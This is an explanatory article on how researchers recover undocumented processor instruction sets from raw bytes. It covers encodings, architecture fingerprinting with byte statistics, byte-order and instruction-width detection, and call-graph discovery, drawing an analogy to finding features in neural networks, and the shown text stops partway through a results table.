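# Inferring undocumented instruction sets, and what it suggests for learning the features of neural networks

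## What is an instruction set, and what is missing when it is undocumented?

An instruction set architecture (ISA), or instruction set, is the full set of operations a processor accepts, along with the bit patterns that encode them and the effects they have. It is the interface between software and hardware. A compiler translates human-written source code into machine code, a long string of bits that the processor splits into instructions and carries out. The compiler has to produce code for a particular instruction set, so a program compiled for an Intel desktop processor will not run on a phone's ARM processor unless other software imitates the Intel chip.

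Intel, ARM and some other firms publish these rules in long manuals. Many manufacturers publish only some of them, or none. Someone who copies the machine code from such a chip gets a file of bytes without the rules for reading it. Researchers have still recovered the rules, in some cases completely, from the bytes, from tools that the manufacturer distributes, or from experiments on the chip. Their work is of interest to people who study neural networks, who also have a large set of numbers that computes something and no vocabulary for reading it, though in their case nobody ever wrote one.

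### The parts of an instruction

Some bits of an instruction, the opcode, select the operation. The rest are mostly operand fields, which specify what the operation works on. An operand can be a register (one of a small number of storage slots inside the processor), an address in memory, or a constant number stored in the instruction itself, also called an immediate.

MIPS, a processor family common in routers, has a typical instruction layout. *Call Graph Discovery in Binary Programs from Unknown Instruction Set Architectures* (Pettersen and Morrison, 2024) reproduces its three formats. Every instruction is 32 bits long and begins with a six-bit opcode. In the arithmetic format, the other 26 bits hold three five-bit register fields, a five-bit shift amount, and six more bits that narrow down the operation. In the jump format, they hold a single target address. The meaning of a bit in the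 middle of a MIPS instruction therefore depends on the opcode. RISC-V, an open instruction set with a public specification, works in much the same way. Its opcode determines the format and the basic function, and a further field called "funct" picks the precise operation (*SimFuzz*, 2026).

Instruction sets also differ in the width of their instructions. *Discovery of Endianness and Instruction Size Characteristics in Binary Programs* (Andreassen and Morrison, 2024) lists 32 bits for 64-bit ARM and 8 to 120 bits for x86-64, the instruction set of Intel and AMD desktop and server chips. If the width is fixed, a reader who finds the start of one instruction also knows where all the later ones start. When widths vary, the reader must decode each instruction to learn where the next begins, and starting one byte too late can produce a different but equally plausible sequence.

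Byte order, or endianness, is the order in which a machine stores the bytes of a number too long to fit in one eight-bit byte of memory. A big-endian machine puts the most significant byte at the lowest address, and a little-endian machine puts the least significant byte there.

A disassembler turns the bits of machine code into lines of readable text, in which each operation has a short name such as ADD, and an assembler turns those lines back into machine code. *uops.info* (Abel and Reineke, 2018), a study of Intel processors, reports that one line of x86 assembly text sometimes has several possible encodings and that programmers cannot in general control which one the assembler picks. Some machine instructions therefore cannot be produced from text, so Pettersen and Morrison's description of the correspondence between text and code as one-to-one is too strong.

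### One word under two rules

Suppose that memory holds the bytes 3A and 25, written in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits. A big-endian machine reads them as the 16-bit word 0x3A25, which is 0011 1010 0010 0101 in binary. Two imaginary processors would divide this word as follows.

| Processor | Bits | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0011 | 3 | opcode: add a constant to a register |
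| A | 1010 | 10 | the register, R10 |
| A | 00100101 | 37 | the constant |
| B | 00111 | 7 | opcode: load a value from memory |
| B | 010 | 2 | the register that receives it, R2 |
| B | 001 | 1 | the register that holds the base address, R1 |
| B | 00101 | 5 | the distance from that address |

Processor A adds 37 to R10, while processor B loads the value five places after the address in R1 into R2. Both are ordinary operations, and the sixteen bits give no reason to prefer either reading. If processor A is little-endian, the same two bytes form 0x253A, which gives opcode 2, register R5 and the constant 58. If opcode 2 means subtraction, the processor then subtracts 58 from R5. The bytes may also be text, since program files contain plenty of it, and in ASCII 3A is a colon and 25 is a percent sign.

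Real encodings can also transform the values they store. *Batteries Not Included* (2022), from the security firm IOActive, gives an example from Blackfin, a processor family from Analog Devices. The instruction 0xE2001000 consists of the opcode E2, which stands for a long jump, and 24 bits that hold the jump distance divided by two, so the stored value 0x1000 means a distance of 0x2000. An analyst who located the field correctly but did not know about the halving would calculate the wrong destination for every long jump. With the manual and code borrowed from an existing disassembler, IOActive's writer needed about a week and a half to build a decoder for the whole instruction set.

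### Encoding, semantics, timing

A missing manual leaves three different gaps, and a researcher can close one while the others stay open.

The encoding is the rule that maps an operation and its operands to bits. The table above gives one encoding for A and another for B.

Semantics is what an instruction does to registers, memory and control flow (the order in which the program's instructions run). Someone who knows A's encoding completely may still not know whether the constant 1111 1111 means 255 or −1, whether a sum too large for the register wraps round to a small number or stops at the maximum, or whether the addition also sets a status flag that a later instruction will test. The text form seldom includes these details. Abel and Reineke give the example of an x86 addition that updates several status flags, none of which appears in the assembly line. The disassembly library that IOActive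 started from had the same limit. It returned a string for each instruction but no information about functions or control flow, so IOActive had to add separately that a long jump moves execution to a new address.

Even a published instruction set can be incomplete. The x86 documentation leaves certain results "undefined", and these results differ between chips. Craaijo et al. (2026) conclude that such cases have no single correct semantics. They cite malware that multiplies two numbers and uses the resulting undefined flags to detect whether it is running on a real processor or in an emulator that an analyst is using to observe it.

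Timing is how long an instruction takes. It is usually measured as latency, the number of clock cycles between the moment an instruction's inputs are ready and the moment its results are. Abel and Reineke note that Intel gives latencies only for what its optimisation manual calls "commonly-used instructions". An instruction may also need one input at the start and another only later, so they define a separate latency for each pair of input and output rather than a single number per instruction. On a desktop processor, an error in these figures can only make a program slower, because the hardware makes each instruction wait for its inputs. On recent NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), the compiler writes minimum waiting times into the machine code, so a wrong figure can produce a wrong result.

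### Why the rules are missing

Commercial secrecy explains much of the missing documentation. Andreassen and Morrison list proprietary instruction sets without available documentation as a common case, and many of these are in small embedded chips. In *No Spec, No Problem*, Faraday Security's account of its own work, Aznarez and Borgogno (2026) mention cars, medical devices, security cameras, routers and connected toys whose code nobody outside the manufacturer can read. They estimate that reverse engineering such a processor traditionally took months of manual work, compared with the week and a half IOActive spent working from a manual.

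NVIDIA's GPUs are only partly documented. The company describes in detail an intermediate language, which its software translates for each chip. But Hayes, Hua and colleagues observe in *Decoding CUDA Binary* that it provides very little information about the hardware instruction sets, which change with almost every generation. Because NVIDIA makes no public commitment to these instruction sets, it can redesign them freely. *CUDA Binary Utilities*, the official reference for NVIDIA's binary tools, has tables of instruction names for recent generations. The tables describe FFMA as "FP32 Fused Multiply and Add" but don't give its bit layout. Wan, Tan and Tian (2026) still describe SASS, the native machine language of these GPUs, as largely undocumented.

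In other cases, a software author invents an instruction set solely to hide how a program works. The author translates the sensitive code into it and ships the result with an interpreter, a program that executes the instructions in place of a processor. Specialists call this a custom virtual machine. Chernov and Troshina (2012), in *Reverse engineering of binary programs for custom virtual machines*, count it among the strongest types of obfuscation. But unlike a secret chip, the interpreter is itself software, so a patient analyst can take it apart and recover the instruction set's rules.

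Finally, a published manual may omit some instructions. *InstrSem* (2026) defines undocumented instructions as bit strings that execute on the hardware but are absent from the specification. The x86 family has a long history of such omissions. In *Breaking The x86 Instruction Set*, Domas (2017) recalls Intel's "Appendix H" (which he classes as a corporate secret), an undocumented execution mode on earlier chips, and password-protected registers in AMD and VIA processors.

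### What a researcher may have to go on

An analyst who has only the bytes is in the weakest position. The bytes contain regularities, because compilers use a few instructions very often and tend to begin and end functions in the same way. But much that could be looked up in one line of a manual remains unknown, including where the code stops and the data starts. Pettersen and Morrison wrote a program that looks for function calls and returns in unknown machine code, but its user must normally first supply the instruction length, the byte order and the limits of the code section.

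Bytes alone also cannot determine what every opcode means, however many bytes we have. If the meanings of processor A's opcodes 2 and 3 were exchanged, so that the old addition subtracted and the old subtraction added, the bytes of any given program would stay the same. Only an assumption about what programs are usually like can favour one reading, for example, that they add constants more often than they subtract them. Chernov and Troshina acknowledge this and present their methods as heuristics that rest on assumptions about the typical structure of compiled code.

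A disassembler from the manufacturer makes the problem much easier because it pairs each machine word with its correct text. If it accepts any word the researcher types in, it also serves as an oracle for the encoding. For processor A, the disassembler prints the word 0x3A25 as an addition of 37 to R10. Changing the last bit changes the constant to 36, and changing the last bit of the first byte instead changes the register to R11. Sixteen such trials, one for each bit, are enough to sketch the layout around this opcode.

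The text is evidence about encoding, however, and a poor guide to the rest of the instruction set. A line that reads ADD doesn't show how the instruction handles overflow or flags. The text can also be wrong or incomplete. Trail of Bits' *Destroying x86_64 instruction decoders with differential fuzzing* (2019) criticises analysis platforms for encouraging people to take disassembled output as ground truth. Gai (2026), in *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra*, found that NVIDIA's disassembler sometimes prints the same text for different 128-bit words, so the original bits can't always be recovered from the text alone.

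The strongest evidence comes from hardware that runs instructions the researcher chooses, because it bears directly on semantics and timing. The researcher sets the registers, runs the instruction, and looks at what changed. One starting state may not be enough to identify the operation. If R10 holds 64 before 0x3A25 runs and 101 afterwards, the instruction may have added 37. But 64 and 37 have no binary digit 1 in the same position, so a bitwise OR or exclusive OR of the two also gives 101. If R10 starts at 1 instead, addition gives 38, OR gives 37, and exclusive OR gives 36. *InstrSem* varies the starting state systematically for this reason, among others, before it proposes a formula for what the instruction does.

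Timing experiments can mislead in the same way. Intel chips break instructions into smaller steps and send each step through one of six or eight exits, called ports. Suppose an instruction, run repeatedly by itself, averages one step at port 0 and one at port 5. Each step may have its own port, but Abel and Reineke show that the same averages can arise when both steps can use either port and happen to divide evenly between them, as with PBLENDVB on Intel's Nehalem chips. They distinguish the two cases by running the instruction alongside others that keep chosen ports busy.

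Testing on hardware has limits. An outsider often cannot load code onto an embedded chip, and results from one chip may not hold for others. Exhaustive testing is possible for processor A, which has only 65,536 different words, but not for x86-64, where the longest instructions have 120 bits and so about 10³⁶ possible values. Experiments also show what instructions do without giving their names, so a disassembler is still useful. Domas (2017), in *Breaking The x86 ISA*, ran generated instructions on x86 processors, compared the results with a disassembler's output, and found undocumented instructions in the chips as well as bugs in the software.

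Even a good manual may not be the most reliable source. In *libLISA*, Craaijo quotes the developer of XED, Intel's library for encoding and decoding x86 instructions, who reports having "found enough errors in the docs" to prefer checking the hardware directly where possible.

### The neural network side

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and the numbers that one layer produces for a given input are its activations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares understanding such a network to reverse-engineering a compiled program. The network's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, correspond to the program's binary; the architecture corresponds to the processor; the activations correspond to memory; and a neuron, or a direction in the space of activations,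 corresponds to a variable. Someone who reverse-engineers a program has to divide memory into variables and work out what each one stands for, and Olah argues that activations need the same treatment. He hopes to divide them into features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents, usually as directions in its activations. A feature basis is a set of features that people can use to write and read the activations, and it may hold more features than the activations have dimensions. One way to look for it is with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. Sometimes the features line up with single neurons, which Olah likens to the way programmers tend to keep related information in one byte when processors operate on bytes. Many neurons, however, respond to several unrelated things. There is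 also no settled definition of a feature. Olah rejects the idea that any function of the input counts, since a detector for "car and cat" would then be as good as a detector for cars, but he admits that a satisfying alternative is surprisingly hard to state. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls the concept "central yet elusive". In Olah's comparison, engineers already know the equivalent of the processor, because they designed the architecture, but they lack the list of variables.

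## How can a known architecture be recognised from raw bytes?

An analyst who opens an unidentified firmware image in Ghidra, a common reverse-engineering program, first has to choose a processor from a list. Some files have a header that identifies the processor, but memory dumps and many embedded programs have no header, and a header can be wrong. In a 2024 post about old Cisco devices, the blog lolcads describes a system image whose header wrongly lists the processor as "VISIUMcore". If the instruction set is already documented, the analyst only needs to identify it, and byte statistics are often enough for that.

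Misidentifying the architecture can ruin all the analysis that follows. Kairajärvi, Costin and Hämäläinen (2019), in *Towards usable automated detection of CPU architecture and endianness*, write that misidentified architectures caused about 10% of failures in firmware analysis. They cite two earlier studies that Costin co-wrote, but don't specify which one counted the failures or how. Costin, Zaddach and colleagues (2014), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of the Security of Embedded Firmwares*, unpacked 32,000 firmware images into 1.7 million files. Costin, Zarras and Francillon (2016), in *Automated Dynamic Firmware Analysis at Scale*, ran firmware in an emulator, which has to imitate a particular processor. They identified each program's architecture from its header or, for raw binaries, from opcode statistics, then chose which processor to emulate based on the number of programs for each architecture.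 When an image contained both ARM and MIPS versions, they tried every architecture they had detected. The 10% is therefore at best a rough guide, since it is a second-hand figure from one research group's firmware collections.

### Why machine code has a fingerprint

According to EVM's *Windrose Fingerprinting of Code Architecture*, the operations that programs use most are usually moves between registers and memory, comparisons, and jumps and calls. Each architecture encodes these operations with its own bit patterns, so the most common byte values differ between architectures. On MIPS, for example, the instruction that loads a word from memory has the opcode 100011. The opcode fills the top six bits of the instruction's most significant byte, so that byte must lie between 8C and 8F in hexadecimal. EVM's charts of two MIPS programs group the byte values in fours, and both charts have one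 of their three largest spikes at this group.

*Automatic Classification of Object Code Using Machine Learning* (Clemens, 2018, first published in 2015) gives two more examples. ARM instructions start with a four-bit condition, which is usually 1110 for "always execute", so ARM code has many bytes that start with the hexadecimal digit E. On x86-64, instructions with 64-bit operands carry an extra byte that starts with 4. Clemens also estimates how much opcodes influence the bytes by dividing opcode length by average instruction length. This gives 6/32, or 19%, for MIPS. For 32-bit x86, where instructions average 3.4 bytes and opcodes take at least one, it gives about 30%, so the opcodes would leave a visible pattern even if the operands were random.

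### Counting single bytes

The simplest fingerprint of an architecture is a byte histogram, which lists the fraction of a file's bytes that take each of the 256 possible values. The list has 256 numbers however long the file is. A classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples, then compares the histogram with those of files whose architecture is known.

Clemens collected 16,785 programs for 20 architectures, mostly from Debian, a Linux distribution available for many processors, and used only their code sections. He trained ten kinds of classifier and tested them on files he had held back from training. Using histograms alone, they classified 87.8% to 94.0% of the files correctly.

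Most of the errors came from MIPS, which exists in a big-endian and a little-endian version with the same opcodes, because a histogram doesn't record byte order. Clemens therefore added four counts. The byte pairs 00 01 and FF FE should be more common in big-endian code, where they occur in the constant 1 and in addresses near the top of memory, and the reversed pairs should be more common in little-endian code. The best classifier then reached 98.3%. For the two MIPS versions, one classifier's F-measure rose from about 0.47 to 0.88. (The F-measure combines the share of a classifier's "MIPS" labels that are correct with the share of MIPS files that it finds, and 1 is perfect.)

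Clemens also tried counting all 65,536 possible pairs, and to his surprise this separated the two versions worse than his four counts did. This is odd because changing the byte order of a four-byte instruction reverses every pair inside it. The cause may be his software rather than the features. In *ELISA* (2018), De Nicolao, Pogliani and colleagues removed the duplicates from Clemens's files and reached an F-measure of 0.99 for both MIPS versions with his original features. They suspect that their different implementation of the same kind of classifier explains the improvement.

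*Binary Analysis with Architecture and Code Section Detection using Supervised Machine Learning* (Beckman and Haile, Idaho National Laboratory, 2020) applies histograms to whole files, including headers and text. Its tool, WiiBin, covers seven architectures common in industrial equipment. Beckman and Haile report more than 80% accuracy from as little as a fifth of a file, but they tested on 28 files that were also in the training data, so the result doesn't measure accuracy on new files. Their method of finding code inside a file is more useful. They cut the file into overlapping 10-kilobyte pieces and run eight classifiers on each. A piece probably contains code if most of the classifiers identify the same architecture, while their results tend to differ on pieces without code.

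### Counting pairs and triples

Granboulan (2017) argues in *cpu_rec.py, un outil statistique pour la reconnaissance d’architectures binaires exotiques* that a processor decodes instructions byte by byte, so the probability of a byte depends on the one before it. His tool, cpu_rec, takes sample code for 72 architectures and tabulates how often every pair of adjacent bytes (a bigram) and every triple (a trigram) occurs in each. The pair table amounts to a Markov chain, a model in which each symbol's probability depends only on the previous symbol.

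To score a sample against architecture a, let p(xy) be the share of adjacent pairs in the sample that consist of x and then y. Let qₐ(y|x) be the probability, estimated from the corpus for a, that y comes after x. The cross-entropy is then

S(a) = − Σ p(xy) · log₂ qₐ(y|x)

where the sum runs over all pairs. S(a) measures how badly the model for a predicts the sample, in bits per symbol, and the architecture with the lowest score wins. Granboulan also calls his measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In this setting, that is S(a) minus the score the sample would get from a model fitted to the sample itself. Since the subtraction is the same for every architecture, the ranking stays the same. A pair that never occurs in the corpus would make the score infinite, so a working program must give unseen pairs a small positive probability.

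Suppose there are only four symbols, 0 to 3, and two architectures, M and N. The next symbol is one higher 70% of the time in M's code and one lower 70% of the time in N's, counting 0 as one higher than 3. In both, each of the other three symbols follows 10% of the time. The sample to identify is 0 1 2 3 0 1 0 1 2, which contains eight pairs of adjacent symbols.

| Pair | Times in the sample | Probability under M | Probability under N |
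|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 1 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

A pair with probability 0.7 costs 0.515 bits and a pair with probability 0.1 costs 3.322 bits. The scores are therefore

S(M) = (7 × 0.515 + 1 × 3.322) / 8 = 0.87

S(N) = (1 × 0.515 + 7 × 3.322) / 8 = 2.97

and M wins easily. A model fitted to the sample itself would score 0.34, so the divergences are 0.52 and 2.63. Given its first symbol, the sample is 7⁶, or about 118,000, times more probable under M than under N. A histogram could not have decided the matter, because all four symbols are equally common in both architectures and each model would score exactly 2 bits. M and N differ only in direction, much like the two versions of MIPS.

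Triples of bytes carry more information than pairs, but there are 16.8 million possible triples. For some rare architectures Granboulan had only about 100 kilobytes of code, in which most triples never occur. A small corpus can still be enough to recognise an architecture. His corpus for CLIPPER, a processor in Intergraph workstations of the late 1980s, came from a communications program called C-Kermit. Using that corpus, cpu_rec found three large regions of code in an Intergraph boot file whose format he didn't know.

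cpu_rec analyses a file through a sliding window, normally 4,096 bytes long, so it can report different results for different regions. It takes about a minute per megabyte. Granboulan presents worked examples, several of them deliberately difficult, but no accuracy rate. The same is true of coderec, which lolcads wrote in 2024 on the model of cpu_rec, with a corpus of about 80 processors. It scores each chunk of a file against the whole corpus, once with pairs and once with triples. The lowest divergence doesn't automatically win. It must lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, or else pairs and triples must agree on an architecture and both lie more than one below. If pairs and triples both pass the stricter test but disagree, coderec follows the triples, which lolcads found more reliable. The post demonstrates the method on the boot memories of two Cisco devices, where the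 rule removed most of the stray matches.

### Code sections, whole files and fragments

Kairajärvi and colleagues, who built the ISAdetect toolset, made the most systematic measurements. They repeated the experiments of Clemens and of De Nicolao and colleagues on a larger collection of 67,285 Debian programs for 23 architectures, about 3,000 for each. Every program had at least 4,000 bytes of code. The researchers described each one by 293 numbers: the 256 byte frequencies, Clemens's four byte-order counts, 31 counts of byte patterns that typically begin or end a function, and two counts of instructions specific to one PowerPC variant.

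The table gives the accuracy of some of their classifiers in three set-ups.

| Classifier | Trained and tested on code sections | Trained on code, tested on whole files | Trained and tested on whole files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.6% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| Support vector machine | 99.7% | 73.2% | 97.4% |
| Logistic regression | 98.8% | 71.8% | 98.2% |
| Neural network | 99.4% | 45.1% | not reported |
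| Naive Bayes | 99.0% | 42.0% | not reported |

The choice of classifier hardly matters on code sections alone. All of the classifiers exceeded 98% except the random tree, which reached 96.5% and which the abstract overlooks in claiming that all of them did. The middle column is closer to the situation of an analyst who has good samples of code and an unknown file with text, tables and padding mixed in. Accuracy there depends heavily on the classifier, and even on the software used to implement it. A second implementation of the random forest, on Microsoft's Azure platform, reached 97.4% on the same task.

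Training on whole files recovers most of the lost accuracy, with a best result of 99.2%. But all the files came from Debian and used the same format, ELF, so the classifiers could also learn from headers and data layout. Kairajärvi and colleagues acknowledge that other formats differ in structure and leave them for future work. A raw dump from a medical device may resemble the training files much less.

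De Nicolao and colleagues report similarly high figures. Their classifier, ELISA, uses logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each architecture and chooses the one with the highest confidence. It was right 99.8% of the time on the code sections of 15,290 programs for 21 architectures, and its F-measure was 0.997 on 3,072 whole Debian files for eight architectures. Kairajärvi and colleagues compare the second result with their middle column and note that they could not match it. However, De Nicolao and colleagues describe a cross-validation on the whole files, so the classifier was trained on some of them and tested on the rest. Their result should therefore be compared with the right-hand column, where the two studies roughly agree.

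The amount of code a classifier needs depends on the method and on how the bytes are sampled. De Nicolao and colleagues cut continuous fragments from code sections and reached an F-measure of 0.90 with 128 bytes and more than 0.95 with 512. In ISAdetect, the support vector machine was right almost half the time with 8 bytes and 90% of the time with 128, while one version of logistic regression needed 2,048 bytes to reach 90%. Clemens reports nearly 90% with 16 bytes, but he drew them at random from across the code section. Sixteen scattered bytes represent a program better than sixteen adjacent ones, which may cover only four instructions, so his figure is too optimistic for someone who has recovered a small fragment.

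Closely related instruction sets remain hard to tell apart, however long the sample. PowerPC shares almost all its instructions with the variant for which ISAdetect has two special counts. The random forest, trained and tested on whole files, mislabelled 200 of about 1,000 ordinary PowerPC files as the variant. Adding the two counts reduced this only to 160.

### Packed and mixed files

These methods assume that the instruction bytes are visible. A packer such as UPX compresses a program and adds a short routine that unpacks it at start-up. Compressed data looks nearly random for any processor, so only the unpacking routine still contains byte patterns that identify the processor. When De Nicolao and colleagues packed 1,745 of their Debian files, ELISA's F-measure fell to 0.28.

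In *The Good, the Bad, and the Binary*, Remigio, Bertani and colleagues, a later group at the same university, removed the compressed parts of a file before classifying it. They divided the file into blocks of 256 bytes and computed the entropy of each, −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), where p(i) is the share of byte value i in the block. The result is 0 if one value fills the block and 8 if all 256 values are equally common. In ordinary programs the highest entropy of any code block averaged between 5.3 and 5.9, depending on the architecture, so they discarded blocks above 6.3. The F-measure rose from 0.20 to 0.72 on packed Debian files and from 0.33 to 0.89 on packed programs from real firmware. Much of the remaining error on the Debian files came from two ARM variants with almost the same instructions, and without one of them the F-measure was 0.91. They point out that someone could defeat the filter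 by inserting constant bytes into the compressed blocks to lower their entropy.

When a file has several kinds of content, the window size affects what cpu_rec recognises. Granboulan ran cpu_rec on a Mac program that contained versions for PowerPC, 32-bit x86 and x86-64. It found only the 3,384 bytes of PowerPC code, because the other two code sections had fewer than 800 bytes each. After he extracted the x86-64 version into its own file, cpu_rec used a smaller window and recognised it. Small regions also produce false matches. In a Windows library for PowerPC, cpu_rec labelled 2,048 bytes of an address table as code for Intel's Itanium.

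Locating the code precisely is harder than identifying the architecture. After identifying the architecture, ELISA labels each byte as code or data using a model that takes neighbouring bytes into account, with an F-measure of about 0.99. But a disassembler needs the exact start of the code, and a few mislabelled bytes can put that start in the wrong place while barely lowering the F-measure. On firmware for little-endian MIPS, Remigio and colleagues found that ELISA placed the start of every code section correctly in only 8.4% of files. Their own model, a neural network with added rules about how functions usually begin, did so in 47.9%.

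### An architecture outside the list

All these tools compare a sample with architectures for which somebody has supplied examples. Suppose a third imaginary architecture, K, usually moves two symbols up, and its code reads 0 2 0 2 0 1 3 1 3. This sample averages 2.97 bits per pair under the model for M and 3.32 under the model for N. The lower score is the better match, so the tool picks M because of a single pair, 0 1, although the code has nothing to do with M. The high score suggests a mismatch, since genuine code for M would average about 1.36 bits, but a program that returns only the best match leaves the score out.

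The classifiers in ISAdetect, ELISA and WiiBin always return a name from their list of known architectures. When Beckman and Haile gave WiiBin a program for the Motorola 68000 family, which it had not been trained on, it returned PowerPC. 68000 instructions vary in length while PowerPC instructions are all 32 bits long, and a PowerPC disassembler would turn the program into nonsense. Beckman and Haile still count the result as an initial success because they regard the two architectures as close relatives; Motorola helped design both, and both are big-endian. cpu_rec can return "None". According to its documentation, users should also ignore small stray matches and treat any result as meaningless if the entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.9. coderec's two-sigma rule also allows it to return no answer, but the rule tests whether one candidate stands out from the rest, so an unlisted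 architecture that resembles a listed one could still pass the test.

Extending the list takes very little knowledge. De Nicolao and colleagues added cLEMENCy, an architecture that the organisers of a hacking contest designed to break analysis tools. It has nine-bit bytes and a byte order that is neither big-endian nor little-endian. ELISA still read the code as eight-bit bytes, which split cLEMENCy's bytes in the wrong places, but it reached an F-measure of 0.93 with 20 sample programs. A fingerprint can evidently work even when the tool divides the code wrongly, so a match gives no information about the encoding. The analyst gets that by using the architecture's name to find its manual or a disassembler.

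Granboulan ran cpu_rec on four firmware files for an industrial controller from B&R Automation, and it recognised only a few fragments, which it labelled as Itanium. When he added one of the files to the corpus, it recognised the other three as the same architecture. He then wrote to the company and learned that the processor was an in-house design on a programmable chip. cpu_rec could now recognise this code, but he still had no opcodes, operand fields or semantics. Even finding the processor's byte order and instruction width would have needed a different kind of analysis.

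## How much of an unknown architecture can be worked out from bytes alone?

An analyst with code for an unknown processor, as Granboulan had, first needs to know its byte order and instruction width. Andreassen and Morrison trained classifiers to estimate both. To simulate an unknown processor, they trained on all architectures but one, tested on the files from that one, and repeated this for every architecture. They averaged accuracy over architectures, so an architecture with one file counts as much as one with thousands.

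### Byte order

To identify byte order, Andreassen and Morrison used whole Debian files from the ISAdetect collection, covering 22 architectures, 12 of them little-endian. They compared using the frequencies of all 65,536 byte pairs with using only the four pairs that Clemens picked out. The best classifier, a random forest, reached 99.4% with the four pairs and 98.6% with all of them. All nine classifiers they tested did better with the four pairs, one of them by 25 percentage points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they used only 100 files per architecture for the full set of pairs to save computing time.

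The average accuracy over 22 architectures was 99.4%, so no single architecture can have scored below about 85%. But the test was easier than analysing a real unknown chip would be. Andreassen and Morrison used whole files because headers and data also follow the machine's byte order, and a raw memory dump may have no header. Many of the "unknown" architectures also had a close relative in the training data. For instance, when one 32-bit ARM variant was left out, another with the same byte order remained. Big-endian MIPS is a harder case because its two relatives in the collection are little-endian, so a classifier that relied on opcodes would probably have given the wrong answer.

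### Instruction width

If every instruction is four bytes long, the opcodes sit four bytes apart, and a byte will tend to resemble the byte four places later. Autocorrelation measures this resemblance. For a string of bytes s₁ to sₙ and a shift, or lag, of k places, pair each byte with the byte k places later. Call the earlier bytes x, the later bytes y and the number of pairs m. The autocorrelation at lag k is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between x and y:

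f(k) = (m Σxy − Σx Σy) / √[(m Σx² − (Σx)²) (m Σy² − (Σy)²)]

It is 1 if the two lists rise and fall in exact proportion, about 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises.

Take the twelve bytes 8 1 0 2 8 3 0 1 8 2 0 3. They might be three four-byte instructions, each with the opcode 8, a register number, an empty byte and a constant. At lag 4 the pairs are (8, 8), (1, 3), (0, 0), (2, 1), (8, 8), (3, 2), (0, 0) and (1, 3). This gives Σx = 23, Σy = 25, Σxy = 142, Σx² = 143 and Σy² = 151, so

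f(4) = (8 × 142 − 23 × 25) / √(615 × 583) = 561 / 599 = 0.94

| Lag | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | −0.12 | −0.77 | −0.15 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The peak at lag 8 comes from instructions two places apart, so we get the instruction width from the spacing of the peaks, not from the height of any one peak. If a one-byte instruction came between the first two instructions, every later byte would shift by one and the opcodes would no longer line up. Variable-width code should therefore have weaker peaks. Real code is much noisier than this example. In Andreassen and Morrison's chart, the average for fixed-width architectures peaks at every fourth byte, but the peaks reach only roughly 0.2.

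To test this, they used cpu_rec's corpus, which has one code-only file for each of 77 architectures, and gave the classifiers the autocorrelations at all lags up to a chosen maximum. Their figures imply that they had width labels for 43 architectures, 25 fixed and 18 variable. The best classifiers got 37 of the 43 right, or 86.0%, while always answering "fixed" would have scored 58.1%. The worst of the nine, a decision tree, scored 67.4%. With 43 files, each error lowers accuracy by more than two percentage points, so picking the best of nine classifiers probably overstates the accuracy a little.

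The classifiers also had to name the instruction width of the 25 fixed-width architectures. The best were right for 22, or 88.0%. Seventeen of the 25 use 32-bit instructions, so always answering 32 would have scored 68.0%. Six use 16 bits, one uses 24 and one uses 128. The classifiers could not get the last two right, because removing the only example of a width from the training data also removes that width from the possible answers. Andreassen and Morrison describe this as two certain errors in 77, but this test had only 25 architectures, so the highest possible score was 92%. The best classifiers missed only one of the other 23, but the test mostly measured whether they could tell 16-bit instructions from 32-bit ones.

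An analyst could read the instruction width from the spacing of the peaks, even if it were a width that no classifier was trained on. This might not have worked for the 24-bit processor, whose peaks did not fall at multiples of three bytes, though one file is not enough to show why. Some of the width labels are also doubtful. The list gives 32 bits for NVIDIA's CUDA, but Gai worked with 128-bit NVIDIA instructions, and it treats RISC-V as fixed at 32 bits, although the paper mentions the 16-bit extension.

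Mistakes accumulate when one estimate depends on another, as Andreassen and Morrison acknowledge. If the three kinds of error were independent and their rates carried over to new chips, an analyst studying a processor with fixed-width instructions would correctly identify all three properties (the byte order, whether the instruction width is fixed or variable, and the width itself) about 75% of the time.

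### Finding calls and returns

Once analysts know where instructions begin, they can look for particular ones. A call is a good first target because its operand often points to another place in the same file, where the analyst can check whether a function seems to start. Pettersen and Morrison based their search on three assumptions from Chernov and Troshina: calls usually contain the address of a function, a function usually starts just after the previous one returns, and calls and returns are among the most common instructions.

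1. It cuts the code into instructions and keeps the 20 most common opcodes as candidates for the call and the ten most common patterns as candidates for the return. For MIPS, a call candidate is a six-bit opcode and a return candidate is a whole 32-bit word.
2. For each call candidate, it reads the remaining bits as an address, or as a distance from the current instruction, and counts how many of them lead to an instruction in the file.
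3. For each return candidate, it counts how many of those destinations have the candidate among the three instructions before them.
4. It scores each pair of candidates and draws a call graph, a diagram of which functions call which, for the best pairs.

Let C be the number of instructions with the candidate call opcode, P the number whose operand leads to an instruction, and V the number whose destination also comes just after the candidate return. The score is

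(2V + P) / 3C

which lies between 0 and 1. V has twice the weight of P because ordinary jumps also lead to valid instructions, but seldom to one just after a return.

Pettersen and Morrison tested the opcode search on six files, built from two programs, the download tool cURL and the networking program OpenVPN.

| File | Highest score | Correct pair |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVPN, MIPS | 0.866 | first |
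| cURL, 64-bit ARM | 0.698 | first |
| cURL, MIPS, recompiled | 0.598 | first |
| OpenVPN, 64-bit ARM | 0.612 | second, with 0.478 |
| cURL, MIPS | 0.389 | not in the top five |
| cURL, x86-64 | 0.001 | not in the top five |

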